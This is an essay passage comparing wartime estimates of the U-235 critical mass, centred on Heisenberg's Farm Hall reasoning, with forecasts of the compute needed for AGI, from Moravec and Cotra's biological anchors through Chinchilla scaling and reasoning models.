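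The next figure comes from a meeting with the armaments minister, Albert Speer, on 4 June 1942. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) dates the meeting to 6 June. Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how large a bomb it would take to destroy a city such as London, and Heisenberg reportedly answered that it would be about the size of a pineapple. Another participant, Erich Bagge, remembered the comparison as a football. A uranium ball 12 centimetres across, about as wide as a pineapple, weighs 17 kilograms, and one the size of a football weighs about 105 kilograms. Either version roughly fits the February report if Heisenberg meant only the U-235.

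This evidence is weaker than it looks because the exchange is known from later recollections, chiefly an interview that Heisenberg gave to the writer David Irving in the 1960s. By then it was well known that a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium, and Heisenberg had a reputation to protect.

### Farm Hall, 6 August 1945

From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. The listeners translated only the passages they thought important and then reused the discs, so most of the original German is lost. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) prints the main exchanges from the day Hiroshima was bombed.

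When the first news arrived before dinner, Heisenberg did not believe the bomb was nuclear. He thought the Americans might have ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure U-235. Hahn asked whether 30 kilograms of pure U-235 would be enough. Heisenberg said it would not go off, because the mean free path was too big. Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to tell him 50 kilograms and was now saying two tons. The transcript has Heisenberg saying ten, but Meyer and Schwarz think this should read two, since that is what Hahn heard. Heisenberg would not commit to a figure. He said the amount might be 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms, and that they did not know the order of magnitude.

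After the BBC's nine o'clock bulletin removed all doubt, Heisenberg and Hahn talked alone. Heisenberg imagined 100,000 mass spectrographs, machines that separate isotopes, each producing a milligram of U-235 a day. Together they would make 100 grams a day, or by his reckoning about 30 kilograms a year. (By coincidence, Frisch and Peierls had assumed the same number of units and the same output for their diffusion tubes in 1940.) Hahn asked whether a bomb would need that much. Heisenberg thought it certainly would, but added that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed anyone could get pure U-235. A few minutes later he explained why a bomb would need about a ton.

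### Eighty steps of six centimetres

Heisenberg's argument starts from the number of nuclei to be split, roughly 10²⁴ in a kilogram of U-235. If each fission releases two neutrons and both split other nuclei, the number of fissions doubles with every generation. Since 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, splitting them all takes about 80 generations.

He then asked how much room 80 generations would take up. He put the average distance between fissions at 6 centimetres. Each new neutron sets off in a random direction, so the path from one fission to the next is a random walk, in which many of the steps cancel out. After N steps of length λ, the typical distance from the start is λ√N. For 80 steps of 6 centimetres this is

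6 × √80 ≈ 54 centimetres

Heisenberg gave the uranium ball a radius of 54 centimetres and mistakenly said it would weigh about a ton. A uranium ball of that size weighs about 12 metric tons. Bernstein and Cassidy put it at 13 tons, three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry.

The more serious mistake is assuming that the ball must be large enough to hold the whole 80-step walk. A chain reaction only needs to produce more neutrons than it loses. With the modern value of 2.57 neutrons per fission, about 61% of them can be lost, so in a ball just above the critical size most neutrons escape and the chain still grows.

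Suppose a smaller ball loses a quarter of its neutrons in each generation. Each fission then leads to 1.5 new ones instead of 2, and the chain takes nearly 140 generations to reach 10²⁴ fissions. At about 10⁻⁸ seconds per generation, the figure that Bernstein and Cassidy use, this takes 1.4 millionths of a second instead of 0.8. The smaller ball needs more generations, whereas on Heisenberg's argument more generations would require a larger ball. (Slower growth does give the metal more time to expand and stop the reaction. That reduces the energy released, but it doesn't change the critical mass.)

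The argument also makes the size of the ball depend on how many nuclei are meant to split, although a true critical mass doesn't depend on this. For a thousand fissions, or ten doublings, it gives a radius of 19 centimetres and a mass of 540 kilograms. Better data would have made the estimate worse, because using the real distance between fissions, about 17 centimetres, raises the result from 12 tons to about 280 tons.

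Meyer and Schwarz add that a random walk has no sharp cutoff in distance. They calculate that a walk of 80 steps has a 68% probability of ending within 54 centimetres of its start. For a probability of 95%, the distance rises to 106 centimetres and the mass to more than 90 tons. At best, then, the method describes a ball so large that hardly any neutrons are wasted. A 12-ton ball would certainly explode, but a ball a hundred times lighter would explode too.

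The numbers Heisenberg used that evening were not the main problem. With his 6 centimetres, his two neutrons per fission and a modern transport mean free path of about 4 centimetres, his own formula of 1939 gives a radius of about 9 centimetres and a mass of a little under 60 kilograms. The random walk therefore made the answer about 200 times larger. Even a cruder rule would have served him better. Bernstein and Cassidy suggest that the critical radius should very roughly equal the mean free path, which makes it 6 centimetres. (They say that such a ball weighs 1 kilogram, but it weighs 17.)

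### The lecture of 14 August

Eight days later Heisenberg presented the correct theory to the other internees in a lecture. It balances the neutrons produced inside the ball against those that escape. He took the critical radius of a ball in a thick tamper to be πl/2, as he had in 1939, and obtained 6.2 centimetres.

A uranium ball of that radius weighs about 19 kilograms. A tamper typically reduces the critical mass by a little more than half, so the equivalent bare sphere would weigh just over 40 kilograms, close to the modern value. The agreement is partly luck. According to McCauley, Heisenberg knew only that the fission cross section for fast neutrons lay between 0.5 and 2.5 barns. If the transport cross section stays fixed, the critical masses at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 11.

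The lecture is good evidence that Heisenberg was able to do the calculation, but weaker evidence of how quickly he would have done it in 1940. Unlike Frisch and Peierls, he knew by 14 August that a bomb had worked and that an aeroplane had carried it, which ruled out anything like 12 tons.

The table lists Heisenberg's known or supposed figures in order. Masses worked out from a size assume solid uranium metal.

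| Date | Occasion | Figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 1939–40 | Report to Army Ordnance | none | Wartime report |
| November 1941 | Conversation with Ardenne | a few kilograms | Ardenne's memoirs |
| February 1942 | Army Ordnance report | 10 to 100 kg | Wartime report, unsigned |
| June 1942 | Answer to Milch | a pineapple (about 17 kg) or a football (about 105 kg) | Later recollections |
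| Before August 1945 | Remarks to Hahn | 50 kg | Hahn's memory, in the transcript |
| 6 August 1945, before 9 p.m. | Conversation at Farm Hall | two or ten tons, then "50, 500 or 5000 kilograms" | Transcript |
| 6 August 1945, later | Conversation with Hahn | at least 30 kg, then about a ton (properly about 12) | Transcript |
| 14 August 1945 | Lecture | 6.2 cm in a tamper (about 19 kg) | Transcript |

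### What Heisenberg knew

Historians and physicists agree that Heisenberg's argument of 6 August was wrong and that his lecture of 14 August was right, but they disagree about what he had understood during the war.

One group holds that Heisenberg had never made a bomb calculation. In *The German Uranium Project* (2000), Hans Bethe of Los Alamos concluded from the transcripts that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945, and so had not worked on atomic bombs. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* also finds that he apparently made no such calculation before the lecture. Popp and colleagues point out that his task was to design a source of heat, and that the German project did no work on U-235 and fast neutrons.

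Heisenberg's admission to Hahn supports this view, as does the lack of any derivation in his wartime reports. But Bethe's wording goes too far. Heisenberg had derived a suitable formula in 1939 but had not applied it to a bomb. McCauley thinks he reconstructed the formula from memory for the lecture.

This group has to explain where the wartime estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms came from. The historian Mark Walker attributes it to Heisenberg, regardless of who wrote the report, and has described Heisenberg's ignorance at Farm Hall as a "temporary confusion". The best evidence for Walker's view is Hahn's remark about 50 kilograms, which Hahn made on the spot as an objection and Heisenberg did not deny. But a temporary confusion doesn't explain why Heisenberg said later that evening that he had never worked out the critical mass.

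In Bernstein and Cassidy's view, Heisenberg did not seem to know even how to define the critical mass, and there is no convincing evidence that he understood bomb physics in detail at Farm Hall or before. Bernstein was less certain when he wrote to Meyer and Schwarz in 2009. He said the exchange with Hahn had always puzzled him, because both Hahn and Ardenne remembered a smaller figure, and he did not see why Heisenberg would get it wrong that evening if he had once got it right.

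The historian Paul Lawrence Rose made the strongest charge, that Heisenberg had relied on the random walk since 1940. Meyer and Schwarz reject Rose's evidence. Rose read n in the ratio n′/n as the neutrons produced inside the uranium, but Heisenberg had defined it as those from the source at the centre. Under Heisenberg's definition, the report of 1939–40 does not support Rose's charge.

Meyer and Schwarz suggest that Heisenberg knew the mass was in kilograms and hid it, because he suspected that the British were listening and wanted to keep German knowledge as a bargaining chip. This is hard to believe. A month earlier he had laughed at the idea of microphones, and by the time he described the random walk to Hahn, he knew that the Allies had a working bomb, so he had no secret left to protect. Meyer and Schwarz therefore explain that conversation separately, saying that he was simplifying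 for a chemist. But a simplification that multiplies the answer by 200 would not have helped a chemist much, and Heisenberg had just agreed that a bomb would need at least 30 kilograms.

Klaus Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war, offers a simpler explanation in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939*: Heisenberg had once made a rough estimate, then spent three years on other things and forgot it. Gottstein is sympathetic to Heisenberg, but his account fits more of the evidence than the others do. It is consistent with both the wartime estimates in kilograms and Heisenberg's admission that he had never worked the number out. Physicists can usually rederive a result they once derived, but a guess is easy to forget. On the evening of 6 August, Heisenberg seems to have had no earlier calculation to rely on, and he improvised badly.

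### The Soviet and Japanese figures

In papers from 1939 and 1940, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich of the Institute of Chemical Physics in Leningrad concluded that fast neutrons could not sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, and that mixing it with ordinary water would not work either unless the uranium was enriched first. According to later accounts, they and Isai Gurevich estimated in 1941 that the critical mass of U-235 was about 10 kilograms. If so, they took up the same question about a year after Frisch and Peierls and got an answer close to the MAUD Committee's 9 kilograms.

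The 10-kilogram estimate needs more support before we can rely on it much, because the figure alone doesn't show what cross section was used or whether the calculation included a reflector. Reed remarks that the history of Soviet developments is always the hardest for Western authors to penetrate.

In Japan, Yoshio Nishina's group at the Riken institute in Tokyo worked for the army. Japan was better equipped than Germany to measure cross sections. Popp and colleagues count two working cyclotrons in Japan in 1939, while Germany had only a very small accelerator in Bonn. Accounts of Nishina's discussions with army officers in 1943 and 1944 also mention about 10 kilograms. It is uncertain whether this was a critical mass for fast neutrons in pure U-235 or an amount for some slower reaction in partly enriched uranium, and the two would not be comparable.

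The Soviet and Japanese figures are both provisional. Even if they were secure, their agreement would prove little, because the MAUD Committee reached nearly the same mass from badly wrong inputs.

### Why nobody in Germany did the calculation

Heisenberg told Hahn that he had never worked out the critical mass because he thought separating U-235 was too hard. Peierls and Bohr had reasoned in much the same way in 1939. All three made this judgment before they knew how much U-235 a bomb would need. Frisch, who was already working on isotope separation, did not make the same judgment.

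In November 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist working in Germany, published a paper in *Annalen der Physik* on the energy needed to separate isotopes. Klaus Fuchs, who was working with Peierls in Britain, read it and noted that Houtermans had not tried to apply his results to a large plant. Judging whether a bomb was practical required combining an estimate of this kind with a critical mass. Frisch and Peierls had done this in a few pages, but no German report is known to have done so.

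Popp and de Klerk argue that the German physicists avoided the calculation on purpose, so as not to provoke political interest in a bomb. If they did, the German case is weak evidence of how easily people overlook a question. Popp was more cautious in 2026, when he and his colleagues called the physicists' motives a matter of speculation. Reluctance may have played a part in Germany, but physicists and officials elsewhere missed the question without it. Peierls, a refugee from Nazi Germany living in Britain, had no reason to keep a bomb from Hitler's enemies, yet he stopped short of the calculation in 1939. American officials had no reason to hold back either, and they were still considering slow neutrons in the spring of 1941.

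The Soviet estimate, if genuine, would mean that a second group asked the question independently within about a year, and that Frisch was not the only person who could have had the idea.

Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb programme was the lack of an equivalent to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms that Army Ordnance received in February 1942 was not an equivalent, because it came without a derivation and the accompanying report said that nobody could yet reliably assess the prospects of making the explosive.

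## Estimates of the compute AGI would need, up to 2022

Training AGI and running it would take very different amounts of computation. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions, multiplications or similar steps, needed to produce the system. The compute needed to run it is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more, to train.

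The early estimates dealt almost entirely with running.

### From the retina to the whole brain

In the early 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers used computers that performed about a million instructions per second. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote that such machines were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. His student Hans Moravec disagreed. As Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he compared switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second, a million times the speed of those computers.

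Moravec later replaced this count with a comparison of function, which he set out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before it passes signals to the brain. It makes about a million such detections per image and handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

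10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec estimated that the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying the retina's 10⁹ instructions per second by this ratio gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The multiplication assumes that brain tissue does as much computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec could reasonably have scaled by neuron count instead. By his figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by that ratio would give 10¹², which is 100 times lower than his estimate by volume. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. (In the 1980s he had scaled by neuron count and got 10¹³, presumably with different counts.)

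Moravec tried to support his estimate of the brain's computing power with a comparison to chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and with a different guess at it, a brain estimate ten times higher or lower would have fit equally well.

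Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold over about twenty years, from 10¹² to 10¹⁴. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the necessary machine in about ten years. By the 1990s, the price of computing had fallen so fast that he expected a $1,000 machine to be powerful enough by the 2020s or about 2030. He expected intelligence to follow soon after affordable hardware, since AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers' computers did.

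### Why the range for the brain is so wide

Carlsmith's 2020 report is the most careful version of the brain-based estimate. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He considered four methods:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do
- scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, as Moravec had done
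- using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, given the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information
- inferring computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain

Carlsmith relied mainly on estimates of the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms. He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Moravec's retina-based estimate of 10¹⁴ falls between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith gave less weight to the retina method because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

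The range covers four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), partly because the figures behind it are uncertain. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal passes through each about 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. The low end of the range combines the lower signal count with one computer operation to reproduce the effect of each signal, and the high end combines the higher count with a hundred operations per signal. Neuroscientists can narrow the estimates of synapse number and firing rate by measurement. The number of operations per signal is harder to settle because it depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour matters for thinking, and neuroscientists do not agree on that.

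Carlsmith also estimated an amount that would be enough, not the smallest amount that would work. Engineers might find a way to do what the brain does with far fewer operations. He noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount is sufficient than that it is necessary.

By his estimate, hardware fast enough to run such a system was already on sale in 2020. A single graphics processor costing about $10,000 performed around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed around 4 × 10¹⁷. Both would also have needed enough memory and memory bandwidth. Machines with human-level general ability still did not exist because no one had the software for them.

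In machine learning, training produces the software. Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998, when he wrote that factory supercomputers, perhaps with 1,000 times a robot's computing power, would train programs to be copied into many robots. Such a supercomputer would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. But he didn't calculate this total, and his dates depended only on the price of the robot's own computer.

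### The target and the training formula

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used his figures to estimate training compute in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 algorithms if researchers had two to five years to work out how. She counted a model as transformative if it would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

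Cotra's target, transformative AI, differs slightly from AGI. She allowed that a model might count as transformative even if people had to make up for some of its weaknesses. A later Open Philanthropy report on the speed of AI progress notes the difference but still uses her framework for AGI.

For most of her estimates, Cotra used one formula:

training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience. Her central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she thought human designs were still somewhat less efficient than evolution's. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Judging from existing networks, the model would have about one parameter for every 30 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10¹⁴ in all, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The constants K and α come from experiments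 on how much more data larger models need. The last term, KP^α, is the number of separate examples the model must learn from.

H is the "effective horizon length", how much experience the model must go through before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a company might need months or years of experience for one example. If H is a thousand times longer and nothing else changes, training takes a thousand times more compute.

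Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She expected short-horizon training to automate a good deal of work, such as customer service and routine coding. But a transformative model might also need the human ability to learn complex new skills over months. Evolution developed that ability through generations that each lasted many years.

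### Six anchors from a lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra was unsure which horizon or biological comparison was right, so she gave each possibility its own probability distribution and weighted them. The lifetime and evolution anchors start from a total amount of computation in nature instead of using the formula.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
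| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
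| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

(Cotra's text starts the long horizon at 8.8 hours. That appears to be a slip, because her median of one year only fits a start at about 12 days.)

The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low for a machine. GPT-3, a 2020 language model that was nowhere near transformative, had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. She raised the median by a factor of a thousand, which she said she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". She then ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of any up to 10²⁷ FLOP, because companies could have afforded such training and would probably have done it if it worked.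 This raised the median further, to 10²⁸ FLOP.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the total computation animals performed per second. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time and that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10,000 FLOP/s. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She saw fairly simple ways to improve on natural selection, such as smaller populations, but did not lower the estimate to account for them. She said that leaving it high was an easy way to compensate for things she might have left out.

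The genome anchor falls between the two and is based on how evolution worked, by searching among compact genomes instead of all possible brains. The human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, so a model with that many parameters would need far fewer examples. Cotra doubted that researchers knew how to design such a model. She also calculated that if genome size determined the cost of training, it would have cost only about $2 million to train a model with as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes to learn new video games as well as a human does, yet nobody had a model that could do this.

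The weights put 35% on anchors that require less compute than the medium horizon and 35% on possibilities that require more, so the median of the distribution falls near the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra on the AI risk podcast AXRP.

### From compute to a date

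To turn this distribution into years, Cotra had to estimate how fast the requirement would fall and how fast affordable compute would grow. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it reached a limit. For the short horizon, she assumed the requirement would halve every three years, or fall tenfold per decade, and she thought it could fall about a hundredfold in all.

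Affordable compute depends on the price of computing and on how much someone will spend. Cotra assumed that the price would halve about every two and a half years. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this would double every two years until it reached 1% of the annual output of the world's richest country. The ceiling is somewhat above what the largest government programmes of the past had taken. (The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American output, by Ord's figures.)

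A rough calculation for 2050 shows how these assumptions combine. AlphaStar, a system that played the computer game *StarCraft II*, took about 10²³ FLOP to train and cost about $1 million. By 2050 the price of compute would have halved twelve times, so a dollar would buy about 4,000 times as much. One per cent of American output, growing at 3% a year, would be about $500 billion, enough to buy about 2 × 10³² FLOP. That would cover the medium-horizon requirement, which would be down to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP if it fell tenfold per decade, but not the long-horizon requirement, which would still be about 10³⁵. Under Cotra's assumptions, transformative AI by mid-century is therefore about as likely as not.

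Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that her own result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In the calculation above, extra spending accounts for a factor of about 500,000 and cheaper hardware for a factor of only 4,000. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much people will be willing to spend.

Cotra described the report as a draft, and in a post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that her figures were "very much in flux". In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040. In an update on her personal timelines, she explained that she now had a more specific and somewhat lower bar for what counted as transformative, that she thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, and that some AI abilities had improved faster than she had expected.

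Of these reasons, the lower bar changed what Cotra was estimating, much as the move from uranium oxide to U-235 did in 1940. Her new view of the horizon changed an important input, since going from the medium horizon to the short one cuts the median requirement by a factor of 3,000. Faster progress was evidence from outside the model, and it didn't measure H or any other term in the formula. Alexander (2026) writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a forecast centred on the 2050s, as Cotra's original one was, "no longer seems plausible".

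### The objection that nobody will take this route

Late in 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the amount of computation a task needs depends on the method, and that engineers will not produce intelligence the way evolution or childhood does. Until we know how their method will turn computation into ability, in his view, the amount used by a brain or by evolution is not a useful guide to the amount they will need.

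Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress assumes that the compute requirement falls steadily, halving every few years. It does not fully account for the possibility that a new method could cut the requirement by several orders of magnitude at once, the timing of which could not be predicted from the record of gradual improvements.

According to Alexander's post, Yudkowsky also compared Cotra with an earlier forecaster, Moravec, who he thought had gone wrong by ignoring training. This is a little unfair to Moravec, who mentioned training but didn't account for it in his dates. The precedent also fits Yudkowsky's argument awkwardly, because earlier forecasters had tended to expect AI too soon, while he thought Cotra's date was too late. He still had to argue that new methods were more likely to speed progress up than to slow it down.

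He reluctantly offered a comparison with biology, suggesting that the compute needed for training lay somewhere between that of a human childhood and that of evolution. In Cotra's terms, that is between about 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, almost exactly the range she had already covered. They therefore disagreed less about the range than about whether we can learn anything by weighting the possibilities inside it.

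In December, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had asked how much compute it would take to build transformative AI by training a brain-sized network with 2020 methods, without claiming that engineers would build it that way. Karnofsky summed up his view of how to use the answer in the title of another post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

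If a known method would work with 10³⁵ FLOP, then 10³⁵ is an upper bound on the compute required, because finding a method that needs less compute would only lower the requirement. A breakthrough of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind would therefore only bring the date forward. If the report's estimate is read as an upper bound, its most useful part is the high probability of transformative AI this century, and the exact median matters much less.

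Karnofsky's reply is convincing about the upper end of the range, but an upper bound alone cannot justify a median estimate. If 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is only an amount that would suffice, then a 50% chance by 2052 is better read as "at least 50%". How much to add depends on the chance of a method that needs less compute, and Yudkowsky said nobody could get that chance from biology. The bound also holds only if the assumed method works. Cotra thought it very likely that some version would work by the time compute reached the evolution anchor, and she left a 10% chance that more would be needed. That is a judgment about machine learning, which counts of neurons or nematodes cannot confirm.

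### Tied to a route, without a neutron balance

The AI estimates, like the uranium estimates of 1939, each depend on an assumed route. Perrin's 40 tons was for natural uranium oxide and did not apply to pure U-235. Cotra's 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP is for training a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020 and does not apply to other methods. Cotra stated her route, whereas people often repeated the uranium figures without naming the material. If Perrin's figure was for fast neutrons, it was not an upper limit even for natural uranium oxide, because no amount of the oxide would have sustained the reaction.

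The AI estimates lack anything like the neutron balance, which defines the critical mass for a ball of U-235. The balance depends only on properties of the metal that physicists could measure without having that much of it.

Cotra's formula resembles a physical law, but it has no condition like the one that determines critical mass. It gives the compute needed to train a model of a given size on a given amount of data, but not which model would be good enough. For that, Cotra relies on a separate assumption, which the Alignment Newsletter calls the key one, that a model using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. A physicist in the same position could calculate the mass of a uranium sphere of any radius but would have to guess which radius was critical.

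The inputs are also harder to measure. Researchers can fit K and α to existing models, but those models do other tasks, and the constants may not hold for a model a thousand times larger. No experiment had measured H. Cotra tried a simple model in which some fraction of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder to tasks ten times longer, and so on. With a fraction of 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 minutes, and with 0.2 it is 4.4 years. Training compute is proportional to H, so the estimates from these two fractions differ about 150,000-fold. In 1943, by comparison, the combined uncertainty in the nuclear data left the critical mass of U-235 uncertain by a factor of ten.

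## How the compute estimates have moved since 2022

Cotra's forecast combined a set of constants, a route (training a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020) and a target (a model that would raise the world's economic growth rate about tenfold). Later work has mostly revised the constants, and the largest revision is to the rate at which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed. The route changed in part in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Some forecasters have also lowered the target.

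### Chinchilla: dividing the budget between size and data

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They asked how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more data. To find out, they trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the results:

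L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that neither size nor data can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. (This α is not the one in Cotra's formula.)

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6ND in all, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can read only half as much. The fitted α and β were nearly equal. In that case, the loss is lowest when A/N^α equals B/D^β, which makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters

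D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses an α of about 0.35 and a B about 2.85 times A, which gives a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. The ratio doesn't depend on the compute budget, so a company with four times the compute should double both the model's size and the amount of training data.

Earlier models were far from this balance. GPT-3 and DeepMind's own Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

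The formula also shows how much compute the old practice wasted. With the constants above, a model trained on one token per parameter needs about twice the compute of a balanced model to reach the same loss. The waste would have grown if companies had kept enlarging their models without adding data. At one token for every ten parameters, a model needs almost nine times the compute of a balanced one.

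Chinchilla revised a constant but didn't change the route or the target. It also hardly changed the biological anchors estimates. Cotra's brain-sized model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, so at 20 tokens per parameter it would train on 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens and use about 10³¹ FLOP, the same as her short-horizon median. The match is partly coincidence, because her formula counts examples that last from a second to 17 minutes, which are much larger units than tokens.

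The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less of a rule than it first seemed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, mentions later work in which better data lowered the best ratio. Companies also now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, spending more on training because a small model is cheaper to run. The compute used to train a commercial model can therefore be well above the minimum for its performance.

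Such scaling laws also gave forecasters a way to estimate the requirement without counting neurons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, estimated how much training compute a language model would need before its writing became hard to tell from a person's. This estimate is an upper bound, because a system could be useful without imitating people so well. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* therefore lowers its estimates by multiplying their distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. The scaling curve comes from measurements, but this hundredfold reduction is a judgment, much like the factor of a thousand Cotra applied to her lifetime anchor.

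### Reasoning models

A language model learns to predict text in pre-training, then learns to answer questions and carry out tasks in post-training. Until September 2024, pre-training typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. OpenAI then released o1, a "reasoning model" whose post-training relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. It learns to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so it also uses more compute on every answer.

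Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these techniques achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, pre-training costs $20 million and post-training still costs $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The paper calls the factor of ten a rough estimate, based on limited data, and says it varies between benchmarks (standard tests).

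This was only a partial change of method, because reasoning models still begin as pre-trained language models. But a company can now get similar results from a large training run and short answers, or from a smaller run and long answers. An estimate of the training compute for AGI is therefore incomplete unless it also states how much compute the system may use while working. Cotra's formula fixed this amount at 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of the model's experience.

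The saving also came largely from a low starting point. Tripling a stage that uses 1% of total compute adds only 2% to the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could increase reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that begins at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months, and the next tenfold increase would multiply the combined compute of the two stages by more than five. Epoch AI expected growth at this pace to last little more than a year.

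### What GPT-5's smaller training run means

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, a million times as much as GPT-2, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

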